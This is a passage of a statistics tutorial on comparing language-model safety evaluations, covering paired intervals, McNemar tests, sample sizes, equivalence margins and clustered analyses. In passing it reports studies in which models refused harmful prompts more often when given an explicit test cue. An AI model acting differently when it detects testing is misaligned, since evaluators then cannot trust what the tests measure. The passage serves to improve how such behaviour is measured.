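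Bowyer and colleagues extended their simulations of single rates to pairs of models, whose results were usually positively correlated. In small samples, intervals based on the central limit theorem and the percentile bootstrap contained the true difference less often than they should. A Bayesian interval that modelled the pairing performed much better.

In further simulations with fixed rates, Bayesian and central-limit intervals had very similar coverage when the two models were equally good, but the Bayesian intervals became more reliable than the central-limit ones as the difference between the models grew. The simple methods were therefore weak mainly at estimating the size of a difference, which is the purpose of an effect-size interval.

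Bowyer and colleagues conclude that all the non-Bayesian methods did badly in the paired setting, but they tested only a few. They left out Tango's score interval and Newcombe's paired interval, and they tested the percentile bootstrap but not BCa. They mention Newcombe only for independent samples, saying that his method is harder to implement and missing from standard libraries. Their results are a good reason to avoid the Wald and percentile intervals with a few dozen prompts, but don't show that researchers need a Bayesian model instead. For single rates, the same paper found that Wilson's score interval did about as well as the Bayesian one.

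The bootstrap did worst with odds ratios. In simulations with independent samples, some of its intervals were so wide that Bowyer and colleagues call them essentially infinite. It also had poor coverage for the F1 score, a measure of classifier accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms. This is a problem for Miller's exception, because the F1 score is not a simple average and is the kind of estimator for which people turn to the bootstrap. The bootstrap can still be unreliable on small samples when the statistic is too complicated for a formula.

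For the F1 score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian alternative that is nearly as easy to program. They start with the four counts of correct and incorrect classifications, add 1 to each, and draw many possible sets of true probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. They calculate the F1 score for each draw and take percentiles of those scores.

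The same approach works for the four cells of a paired table. For the harmless English prompts where Gemma's only change was one new refusal, it gives an interval of about −1.1 to 2.4 points, compared with 0.0 to 1.5 from the bootstrap. Unlike the bootstrap, it allows for changes that didn't occur in the sample. However, its prior adds one imaginary prompt to each cell, which has little effect with 200 prompts but can dominate the result with 10.

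For a plain difference between two paired rates, Newcombe's or Tango's interval is therefore the better default. The bootstrap is worth using for averages, ratios and comparisons of effects if there are at least a few hundred prompts and the discordant pairs go in both directions.

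## How many prompts are needed, and when is "no difference" shown?

A test with too few prompts will usually miss a real difference between two models, so researchers need to calculate how many they need before running it. In a paired comparison, that number depends on both the size of the difference and how often the models disagree. The same calculation helps readers judge a reported "no difference", which may only mean that the test used too few prompts.

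### The fewest discordant pairs that can be significant

A single exact McNemar test needs at least 6 discordant pairs to reach the 0.05 level, even if they all go the same way. The Holm correction raises the minimum:

| Tests corrected together | First Holm cut-off | Fewest discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 8 |
| 24 | 0.0021 | 10 |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 11 |

Disagreements rarely all go one way, so most studies need more than this. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for fairness, calculates that detecting a 3:1 split with 80% power takes about 30 discordant pairs. Its designers raised the refusal test from 30 pairs of prompts to 50, but if 30% of those are discordant, there are still only 15 discordant pairs. With 15, the exact test has 80% power only if about 84% of the disagreements go the same way. They accept that the refusal test can detect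 only strong asymmetries.

### A sample-size formula for paired prompts

Researchers planning a study usually have a gap in mind, such as 5 percentage points, rather than how the disagreements will split between the models. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, explains that power also depends on how lopsided the disagreements are, which for a given gap depends on how many there are. With a 5-point gap, 92% of the disagreements go against the worse model if the models disagree on 6% of prompts, but only 66% do if they disagree on 16%.

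Let δ be the gap and ψ the share of prompts that are discordant. The standard error of the observed gap is √(ψ/n) if the two models are equally safe and √((ψ − δ²)/n) if the gap is real. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 of the first standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must exceed that cut-off by 0.84 of the second. Solving for n gives

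n = [ 1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²) ]² ÷ δ²

With 16% discordant pairs and a 5-point gap, the bracket is 0.784 + 0.334 = 1.118. Its square is 1.25, and dividing by 0.0025 gives 500 prompts for the asymptotic test. The exact test is more conservative and would need about 540.

If each model instead got its own prompts, detecting unsafe rates of 12% and 17% would take roughly 780 prompts per model. The paired design therefore needs 1,000 responses in total, compared with 1,560. The saving depends on how often the models fail on the same prompts:

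| Design | Gap | Discordant prompts | Prompts for 80% power (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, one model never fails alone | 12% against 17% | 5% | 155 |
| Paired, failures often coincide | 12% against 17% | 16% | 500 |
| Paired, failures independent | 12% against 17% | 25% | 780 |
| Separate prompts | 12% against 17% | – | 780 per model |
| Paired, as in the 2–14 table | 12% against 24% | 16% | 85 |
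| Paired, as in the 10–22 table | 12% against 24% | 32% | 170 |
| Separate prompts | 12% against 24% | – | 160 per model |

The 100 prompts given to both models A and B were enough to detect a 12-point gap if the models mostly failed on the same prompts, but not if they mostly failed on different ones.

When the number of prompts is fixed, researchers can solve the formula for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that the test would detect 80% of the time. It is approximately 2.8 × √(ψ/n), or 2.8 standard errors. For 100 prompts with 16% discordant, this is 11 points. An observed gap of 8 points would still be significant, because significance requires only 1.96 standard errors, but the test would miss a true 8-point gap about half the time.

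Two comparisons on the same prompts can therefore differ in sensitivity. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) audits methods for answering questions about long videos. It describes a 3.0-point gain from supplying extra evidence as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from choosing different video frames, because the evidence changed the outcome on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions.

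Researchers seldom know the discordant share in advance. It must lie between the difference of the two unsafe rates and their sum, so for rates of 12% and 17% it could be anywhere from 5% to 29%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) uses a regression on earlier models' results to predict how often two models will agree on a benchmark, given the baseline model's accuracy and the expected improvement. A safety team can also estimate the share through a pilot or a blinded review. In a blinded review, the team counts the disagreements partway through the study without looking at which model did worse, then adjusts the number of prompts while keeping the target gap fixed.

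### Several answers per prompt

Miller gives a more general formula, which also covers partial scores and repeated answers:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B ) ÷ δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the two models' true average scores. σ² is the average variance of one model's scores on the same prompt, and K is the number of answers per prompt. With one safe-or-unsafe answer per prompt, the sum in brackets equals ψ − δ², so the formula gives 495 prompts for the 5-point example, almost the same as before.

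Miller's example assumes no randomness in the answers and an ω² of 1/9. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 comes from the worked example in which he understated the gain from pairing. With the correct reduction of a half, ω² is 1/12 and 727 questions are enough. His advice is still reasonable for differences of this size, but it depends on these invented inputs.

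Sampling more answers per question reduces the σ² terms but leaves ω² unchanged. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, because the study would still have 198 questions.

Collecting several answers to each prompt reduces the number of prompts a study needs but increases the total number of responses. Suppose about two-thirds of the variance in the 5-point example (0.100 of 0.1575) comes from the models varying their answers to the same prompt. With 5 answers per prompt, the study would need about 245 prompts instead of 495, but more than 1,200 responses from each model. That is worthwhile if experts have to write each prompt by hand, but if prompts are plentiful, new ones add more information than repeats. McNemar's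 test requires a single outcome per prompt, so a study with repeated answers has to compare each prompt's average score instead.

### When a test finds nothing

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) is about claims that a compressed model, one made smaller so that it takes fewer resources to run, is nearly as good as the original. The researchers committed in advance not to treat finding no difference as evidence that the models are equivalent, because a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference.

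*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, a later study by Yang and Wang, shows that a p-value of 1 can be weak evidence of no difference. They gave models 18 problems about turbine disks spinning faster than their bursting speed, which a model should reject as impossible. They then repeated the problems with a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Opus 5.5 rejected all 18 problems both times. With no discordant pairs, McNemar's test gives p = 1, but the interval for the change runs from −18 to +18 percentage points. The result is consistent with the scoring rule having no effect, but also with it making the model fail to reject one impossible problem in six.

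The study was also too small to confirm a very large effect. Opus 5 rejected 9 of the 18 problems without the scoring rule and all 18 with it, the largest improvement possible. The exact p-value for this 9–0 split is 0.004, but the Holm correction for 40 tests raises it to 0.14. The interval for the improvement, which isn't corrected for the number of tests, is 23 to 71 percentage points. It would be wrong to report that the scoring rule had no effect on Opus 5.

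Yang and Wang simulated the power of a later experiment before running it. The experiment compared two answer formats on impossible problems, using 80 pairs of results from three models. When the new format added rejections on 25% of pairs and removed none, 87% of simulations met their criterion for success. When it added rejections on 30% of pairs and removed them on 5%, the net gain was the same, but 80% of simulations met the criterion because more pairs disagreed.

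Both formats in this comparison came with a reference sheet that stated the physical limit. In the experiment, the models rejected 79 of 80 problems with one format and 80 of 80 with the other, so there was only one discordant pair. The simulations had assumed room for improvement, but there was almost none. A similar problem affects safety tests on which every model already refuses nearly everything.

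### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

To support a claim of "no difference", researchers must first set a margin below which they would ignore a difference. They then run an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, and researchers claim equivalence only if the data reject it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof.

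The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). The first has the null hypothesis that B is worse than A by at least the margin, and the second that B is better by at least the margin. The tests show equivalence if both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test has its full 5% in one tail.

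Suppose A is a released model and B an updated version. On 500 shared prompts, 20 draw an unsafe response only from A and 22 only from B. The gap is 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4 points, and its standard error is

√( 42 − 2²/500 ) ÷ 500 = 1.30 points

The 90% interval is therefore 0.4 ± 1.645 × 1.30, or about −1.7 to +2.5 points. This lies inside a 3-point margin, so the models are equivalent by that standard, but it does not show equivalence within 2 points. McNemar's test gives p = 0.76, which does not show equivalence at either margin.

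A developer checking an update usually only needs to rule out a deterioration. A non-inferiority test does this with just one of the two one-sided tests used for equivalence. Here B passes with a 3-point margin because the upper limit is 2.5 points. At the stricter 2.5% level common in clinical trials, the upper limit is 2.9 points, so B would still pass. Non-inferiority is the better choice for a safety update because a model that became much safer would fail an equivalence test. Equivalence tests suit changes that should not shift behaviour in either direction, such as compression.

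Both tests need many prompts when the margin is narrow. If the two versions are in fact equally safe and 8.4% of prompts are discordant, as in this example, 80% power requires:

| Margin | Prompts for non-inferiority | Prompts for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 210 | 290 |
| 3 points | 580 | 800 |
| 1 point | 5,200 | 7,200 |

With 500 prompts, the developer had only about an even chance of showing equivalence within 3 points.

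The choice of interval matters when there are few discordant pairs. If two versions agree on all 18 problems, the Wald and bootstrap intervals have zero width and fit inside any margin, so a tiny test would appear to prove perfect equivalence. Newcombe's 90% interval for two models with no failures in 18 prompts is −13 to +13 points. If neither model fails, the test needs at least 88 prompts for this interval to fit inside a 3-point margin.

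A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the equivalence margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, a program that organises its work into steps or divides it among several copies of the model. The ReAct scaffold changed the scores significantly overall (adjusted p = 0.017), but the change was equivalent to zero within a margin of 2 points.

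The results were less reassuring for separate benchmarks, where only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the 2-point standard. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the interval for ReAct was −0.7 to +0.3 points, while the other two scaffolds changed the score by about 8 points.

### Who should set the margin

The conclusion depends directly on the margin, and researchers justify their margins in very different ways:

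- *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses 2 points, the smallest difference that its researchers think could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the gap between its top group of models and the next was 30 to 48 points.
- *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations and less than the usual disagreement between human raters.
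- *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, uses 10 points to match the width of its difficulty bands.

The first of these is the best approach for safety work because it starts from a decision. Neither the gap between two groups of models nor the disagreement between raters shows how much extra harm is acceptable. In *NOLLI*, McNemar's test found differences of up to 4.8 points in four models that were equivalent within 10 points. Differences of that size may be negligible for puzzles, but they wouldn't be for how often a model helps with a weapon.

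A safety margin should be based on the consequences of the difference it allows. If a service receives a million harmful requests a month, a 3-point margin allows up to 30,000 more unsafe responses. The margin should also depend on the baseline, because three points is a modest change for a model with an unsafe rate of 24% but would let a rate of 1% quadruple. At such a low rate, a ratio or a much smaller number of points makes more sense, although it requires many prompts. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 prompts without a failure just to bring one model's upper limit down to 1%.

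Developers should not set the margin alone, since a wide one makes their updates easier to approve. For a high-stakes release, the people who would answer for the extra harm are better placed to choose it. They might be a regulator, a customer or a safety team that can block the release. They should write the margin down before anyone sees the results. Reporting results for other margins is also good practice, as *Response drift across frontier large language models* does with 3 and 7 points, as long as readers can tell which margin was chosen first.

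Small permitted losses can also add up. If each of ten updates is allowed to be up to 3 points worse than the previous version, the final model could be nearly 30 points worse than the first even though every update passed. Developers can prevent this by also testing each update against a fixed earlier version.

When nobody has set a margin, researchers can still report the smallest one their data would have satisfied. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls this an exclusion bound because it rules out larger effects but does not show that smaller ones are negligible. One of its bounds, 0.43 standard deviations, was so wide that the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

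### A test for drift in a model's behaviour

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) combines power calculations and exclusion bounds in one safety test to measure how much a model's behaviour changes after fine-tuning (further training). Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all.

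He then tested the models on three sets of prompts. The first has 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, and measures whether a model declines resources or powers its task doesn't require. The second has 30 questions about accepting human oversight, and the third has 35 harmful requests. Another language model labelled the replies.

First he checked how often the test gave a false positive. Each model version answered every prompt twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions on self-interest, 1 of 40 on oversight and none of 40 on harmful requests. These results are close to the expected 5%, but 40 comparisons are a limited check. Even if the comparisons were independent, the Wilson interval for 2 of 40 would run from 1.4% to 16.5%.

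The same-model check also helped show where the noise came from. The labelling model accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and most of the rest came from variation in the tested models' own answers. Kaplan concludes that adding questions would improve precision more than using a better labelling model.

He also reports the minimum detectable change. For self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with step-by-step reasoning on, because that model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time and its answers varied little. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct advice alone lowered its refusal of harmful requests from 87% to 79% with reasoning on, a drop too small to distinguish from noise. Most developers would care about a drop of that size, but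 35 requests were too few to confirm it or rule it out.

Many published rates of this kind are below 1%, where the problem is worse. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

For comparisons that found no significant change, he gives the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Three of the self-interest results show how much these bounds can differ:

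| Comparison | Change in points | 90% interval | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful advice against none | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful advice against none | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | ±9.2 |
| Llama, correct advice against no fine-tuning | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | ±8.6 |

A conventional test would find "no significant difference" for all three, but only the first rules out a change of 5 points. Kaplan says he did not fix this 5-point reference before the measurements, so these are exclusion bounds and not formal equivalence tests. Even the first bound is somewhat optimistic, because the interval doesn't include variation between servers. He ran the two versions on different servers, and readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

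In a small study with low power, the effects that stand out also tend to be the ones that chance has exaggerated, so some shrinkage is normal when they are measured again. For example, a preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour with few questions on each, and self-interest fell by about 18 points after fully harmful training. Kaplan chose self-interest for the main study partly because of that large fall. With new questions, the fall was 12 points.

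The bound of ±2.9 points applies only to Qwen with its reasoning switched on. When Kaplan retested the same two fine-tuned versions with reasoning off, the one trained on 75% harmful advice scored 30 points lower on self-interest than the one trained on correct advice. The bound therefore doesn't apply if an operator turns reasoning off to save money.

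## What if the responses are not independent?

Kaplan's self-interest test has 180 prompts, made up of 30 questions in six wordings each. A model that turns down extra resources in one wording will probably do so in the other five, so the 180 replies hold less information than replies to 180 unrelated questions would. Kaplan therefore treated the questions as independent, rather than the replies, and computed his intervals by resampling whole questions.

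Safety tests often produce clusters of related responses. Researchers may send one prompt ten times, word a scenario in five ways (Lyu and colleagues), or translate a request into five other languages (Garg and colleagues). They may also insert hundreds of requests into a few attack templates, so that one weakness in the model shows up in many responses.

### The design effect

Take m responses from one cluster, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is

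[ mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² ] ÷ m² = (σ² ÷ m) × [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

If the responses were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ² ÷ m. Correlation between responses multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative.

If model A answers 100 prompts 10 times each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 responses then carry as much information about A's overall unsafe rate as 182 independent ones. The last column assumes that the rate is 12%:

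| Correlation within a prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 110 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 3.2 |

Repeating the same prompts soon adds little. However many times A answers the 100 prompts, the equivalent number of independent responses can't exceed 100 ÷ ρ, which is 200 here. For repeated answers to one prompt, ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. Wang calls this variance data noise, and only new prompts reduce its effect.

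### Clustered standard errors

Researchers don't need to know ρ to correct a standard error. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences that takes the correlation from the data:

SE = (1 ÷ n) × √( Σ over clusters of [ Σ within the cluster of (score − average score) ]² )

Here n is the total number of responses. The formula adds up the deviations inside each cluster before squaring them. If a cluster's deviations all have the same sign, their squared sum is large. If they are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

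Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM poses the same mathematics problems in several languages. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
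| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

DROP has the most questions but provides less information than RACE-H because its clusters are larger, at about 16 questions per passage against 3, and the answers within them are more correlated. The information lost to clustering therefore has to be measured for each test. The threefold figure comes from different questions about shared passages, although the paper on *evalci*, the software library for comparing evaluation results, cites it as an effect of sampling the same item repeatedly.

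To compare two models, the same formula can be applied to the differences between their scores. In an invented example, Miller gives two models MGSM scores of 75.3% and 78.0%. With ordinary standard errors of 0.9 points each, the 2.7-point gap is significant even without pairing (p = 0.03). The gap is not significant when the paired and clustered standard error, 1.7 points, is used instead.

### Why a contrast can still be precise

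Clustering does less damage to a comparison when every cluster contains both conditions, because shared difficulty drops out of the difference, as in any paired design. What remains is the variation in the answers and any variation between prompts in the size of the gap. With m answers per prompt from each model and n prompts,

variance of the gap = [ ω² + 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ m ] ÷ n

where ω² is the variance between prompts of the true gap. This is the bracket from Miller's power formula, for two models with the same σ² and ρ.

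Suppose both models have unsafe rates near 18%, with ρ at 0.5 and 10 answers to each of 100 prompts. Treating all 2,000 responses as independent gives the gap between the models a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The correct standard error is 1.2 points if the gap is the same on every prompt, but 2.3 points if the gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points. Ignoring the clustering by prompt can therefore overstate or understate the uncertainty in a comparison.

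### Why pooled repeats break McNemar's test

Suppose that A and B answer the 100 prompts ten times each, with 120 and 240 unsafe responses in total:

| Prompts | A unsafe, out of 10 | B unsafe, out of 10 | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | −2 |

A's answers to a prompt have no natural pairing with B's, because A's third answer is no more connected with B's third than with B's seventh. If an analyst pairs them in file order anyway and runs McNemar's test on the 1,000 pairs, the result depends on that order. The number of discordant pairs can be anywhere from 160 to 280, and McNemar's statistic anywhere from 51 to 90.

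All of these values are too large for a claim about the wider population of prompts. The test treats the discordant pairs as independent, but the ten pairs from one prompt reflect the same strengths and weaknesses. If the differences from one prompt had a correlation of 0.1, a pooled test at the 0.05 level would give a false positive about 16% of the time, rising to about 40% with a correlation of 0.5. The pooled test is defensible only for asking whether the models differ on these 100 prompts.

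Cochran's Q has the same problem. If every model always gave the same response to a given prompt, running each prompt ten times and pooling the responses would multiply Q by ten without adding any information. Garg and colleagues avoided this by calculating Q separately for each model and language, so each request appeared only once in each test.

### Treating each prompt as one unit

The simplest remedy is to average each model's scores on each prompt and analyse the 100 differences between the models. In the example, these differences average 12 points with a standard error of 2.4, which gives an interval of 7.4 to 16.6 points. When every prompt has the same number of answers, this method matches Miller's clustered formula, except that it divides by 99 instead of 100.

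Researchers who want a test in McNemar's form can use a clustered version. Nancy Obuchowski published one in 1998, and Valerie Durkalski and colleagues published another in 2003. Obuchowski's test gives every pair of responses equal weight, whereas Durkalski's gives every cluster equal weight, which matters if some prompts have many more answers than others. When clusters are equal in size, both come very close to

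χ² = (Σ Dₖ)² ÷ Σ Dₖ²

where Dₖ is B's number of unsafe responses to prompt k minus A's. For the table above, this is 120² ÷ 700 = 20.6, far below 51 but still strong evidence of a difference. The order of the answers doesn't affect it. With one answer per prompt, every Dₖ is −1, 0 or 1, and the formula becomes McNemar's.

A permutation test avoids the chi-squared approximation, as it does for Cochran's Q. When responses are clustered by prompt, the analyst has to shuffle the model labels once per prompt, so that all of a prompt's responses are relabeled together. With two models, each shuffle either swaps A and B for the whole prompt or leaves them as they are.

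Researchers can get an interval for a more complicated effect size with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. *evalci* has a function for this, which suits both repeated answers and questions that share a passage. Its Wilson and Clopper-Pearson functions assume independent scores, so users with clustered scores have to choose the clustered function themselves.

### Regression with GEE

Averaging becomes awkward when a study varies several things at once. Garg and colleagues varied the cue, the language and the model, and wanted the effect of each with the others held fixed. They used logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of refusal:

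log( p ÷ (1 − p) ) = baseline + effect of cue + effect of language + effect of model

Generalized estimating equations (GEE) relax ordinary logistic regression's assumption that responses are independent. The analyst specifies the clusters and a "working" pattern of correlation within them, here a single correlation for any two responses to the same request. GEE uses this pattern to weight the data, then computes standard errors from the observed variation between clusters, much as Miller's formula does. With many clusters, the standard errors remain valid even if the working pattern is wrong. This matters here because a single correlation is probably too simple, as one model's responses to two translations of a request are probably more alike than responses from two different models.

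The fit for harmful prompts used 23,874 responses from 199 requests, or about 120 per request. The estimated correlation within a request was 0.45, so the design effect for the overall refusal rate is about 55. The data therefore estimate that rate only about as precisely as 440 independent responses would.

Clustering widened the intervals for the cue effects much less than the interval for the overall rate. The explicit test cue had an odds ratio of 2.85 relative to the plain cue, with a 95% interval of 2.37 to 3.43. On the log scale, this interval is roughly 1.6 times as wide as one that treats the responses as independent, whereas the factor for the overall rate is about 7. Comparing cues within each request removed most of the widening. The widening that remains suggests that the cue affected some requests more than others.

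#### An odds ratio is not a ratio of rates

An odds ratio of 2.85 doesn't mean that the models refused 2.85 times as often. They refused 75.5% of harmful prompts under the plain cue, and 2.85 times that would be 215%. The averages of the published rates show how differently the measures behave:

| Comparison with the plain cue | Odds ratio from GEE | Refusal rate | Ratio of rates | Change in points |
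|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit test cue, harmful prompts | 2.85 | 75.5% → 89.2% | 1.18 | 13.8 |
| Metadata tag, harmful prompts | 1.82 | 75.5% → 84.5% | 1.12 | 9.0 |
| Explicit test cue, benign prompts | 1.83 | 6.0% → 9.9% | 1.65 | 3.9 |

The last two rows have almost the same odds ratio, but the change in percentage points is more than twice as large in one as in the other. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of rates only when both rates are low.

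The regression also gives each factor one effect, averaged over the others, which can hide opposite effects. For harmful prompts in Kannada compared with English, the pooled odds ratio is 0.97, close to no difference, but separate regressions for each language model give 5.31 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.59 for Qwen3-32B. Garg and colleagues point out this problem and report the language effects for each model.

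Grouping by request also determines what the results can generalise to. The intervals allow for a new sample of requests but treat the six languages and four models as fixed, so they don't show how the cue would work in a seventh language.

### Mixed models and the NIST guidance

A mixed model handles clusters by giving each prompt its own term in the regression:

log( p ÷ (1 − p) ) = baseline + effect of cue + uᵢ

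where uᵢ measures how readily the model refuses prompt i. The analyst assumes that the uᵢ follow a normal distribution and estimates its spread. When the outcome is yes or no, the full name is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM).

GEE and mixed models estimate different effects, so their odds ratios differ even when both are correct. Suppose a language model refuses one prompt 20% of the time and another 80% of the time, and a cue multiplies the odds of refusal by 4 on both. The rates rise to 50% and 94%, so the average rises from 50% to 72%, an odds ratio of only 2.6. A mixed model estimates the effect on a given prompt, which is 4, while GEE estimates the effect on the average rate, which is 2.6. Someone who wants to know how a cue changes a model's overall refusal rate needs the GEE estimate.

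*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is the full version of the NIST guidance, AI 800-3, and argues for using mixed models in AI evaluation. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The guidance asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating accuracy on the benchmark itself or on all similar questions, and to disclose the assumptions behind the analysis.

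Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy in the wider population need different intervals. According to NIST's summary, the usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n, gives unnecessarily wide intervals for accuracy on the benchmark. The same intervals are valid for the wider population, but running more trials per question makes them narrower, and a mixed model narrows them further. The accuracy estimates were similar under all the methods. The mixed model's extra precision depends on its assumptions, and Keller and colleagues claim it only for well-specified models.

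A mixed model can also show how two tasks with similar average scores differ. The tested language models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent when answering the same question again, but their success varied more from one question to another. In a safety test, a mixed model could similarly distinguish a model that always fails on a few prompts from one that occasionally fails on many. A developer could patch the first model by studying the prompts it fails on, but this approach wouldn't work for the second.

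These benchmarks measure ability, and the advantage may not carry over to a safety test with very few failures. If a model fails on 3 of 100 prompts, there is little data for estimating how much prompts differ.

### When there are few clusters

All these methods depend on the number of clusters, no matter how many responses each one contains. A test with 5 attack templates and 2,000 responses has only 5 independent units for a claim about attack templates in general.

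| Method | What it estimates or tests | With few clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Average per cluster, then a paired t-interval | Average gap, with clusters weighted equally | Replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier: 2.20 for 12 clusters, 2.78 for 5 |
| Clustered McNemar test | Whether the average gap is zero | Chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable |
| Swapping labels by cluster | Whether the models are interchangeable within clusters | Remains valid, but can't reach p < 0.05 with fewer than 6 clusters |
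| Resampling clusters | Interval for almost any effect size | Intervals too narrow; the standard error is about 11% too small with 5 clusters |
| GEE | Effect on the average over all prompts | Standard errors too small; needs a small-sample correction below roughly 40 clusters |
| Mixed model | Effect on a given prompt, and the spread between prompts | Leans heavily on the assumed distribution |

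Bowyer and colleagues tested Miller's clustered standard error in simulations with 3 to 100 questions. Intervals based on it contained the true rate less often than they should, and so did intervals that ignored the clusters. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every size. But the simulated data came from the same kind of model that the Bayesian analysis assumed, which gave it an advantage. Real clusters may not follow that pattern, and 5 clusters are too few to check. Writing more templates or scenarios is the better remedy.

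### Which source of variation matters most

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation in each model's answers to the same question usually adds more uncertainty to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models would need an 11-point gap for significance in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

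That is a good reason to collect repeated answers when comparing similar models, but the choice of prompts still adds uncertainty. Some teams run the same test several times and report the spread of the results as their uncertainty, but Wang notes that this leaves out the data noise entirely.

The measuring process can also create clusters. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that when one language model judges every response with one set of instructions, its leniency or strictness affects the whole dataset. In effect, the entire study is one cluster. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this error, but it does narrow an ordinary 95% interval around a value that depends on the judge, so the interval becomes less reliable as the test grows.

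Messing used a mixed model to estimate the size of this problem on 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges rated every response under several versions of the instructions. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Their disagreements over particular responses added 16.7%, and their different reactions to the wording of the instructions added 12.4%. The wording by itself and repeated ratings by the same judge each contributed less than 0.5%.

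In this application and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error in the safety test by 49%, at nine times the cost. Running every combination would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Messing's corrected interval allows for judges that the study didn't use. He acknowledges that this makes it too wide for a claim about this panel alone. Three judges also give only a rough estimate of how much judges differ. The 141 responses came from four models answering the same 36 prompts, but the analysis treats each response as a separate item. If responses to the same prompt tend to agree, even the corrected standard error could be too small.

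Wang found it valuable to repeat the tested models' answers, while Messing found it nearly worthless to repeat the judges' ratings of fixed answers. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of repetition. The two also studied different quantities. Messing's correction matters most for an unsafe rate reported on its own. In a comparison, a strict judge lowers both models' scores, so much of the judge's effect cancels, as a prompt's difficulty does.

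### Temperature zero

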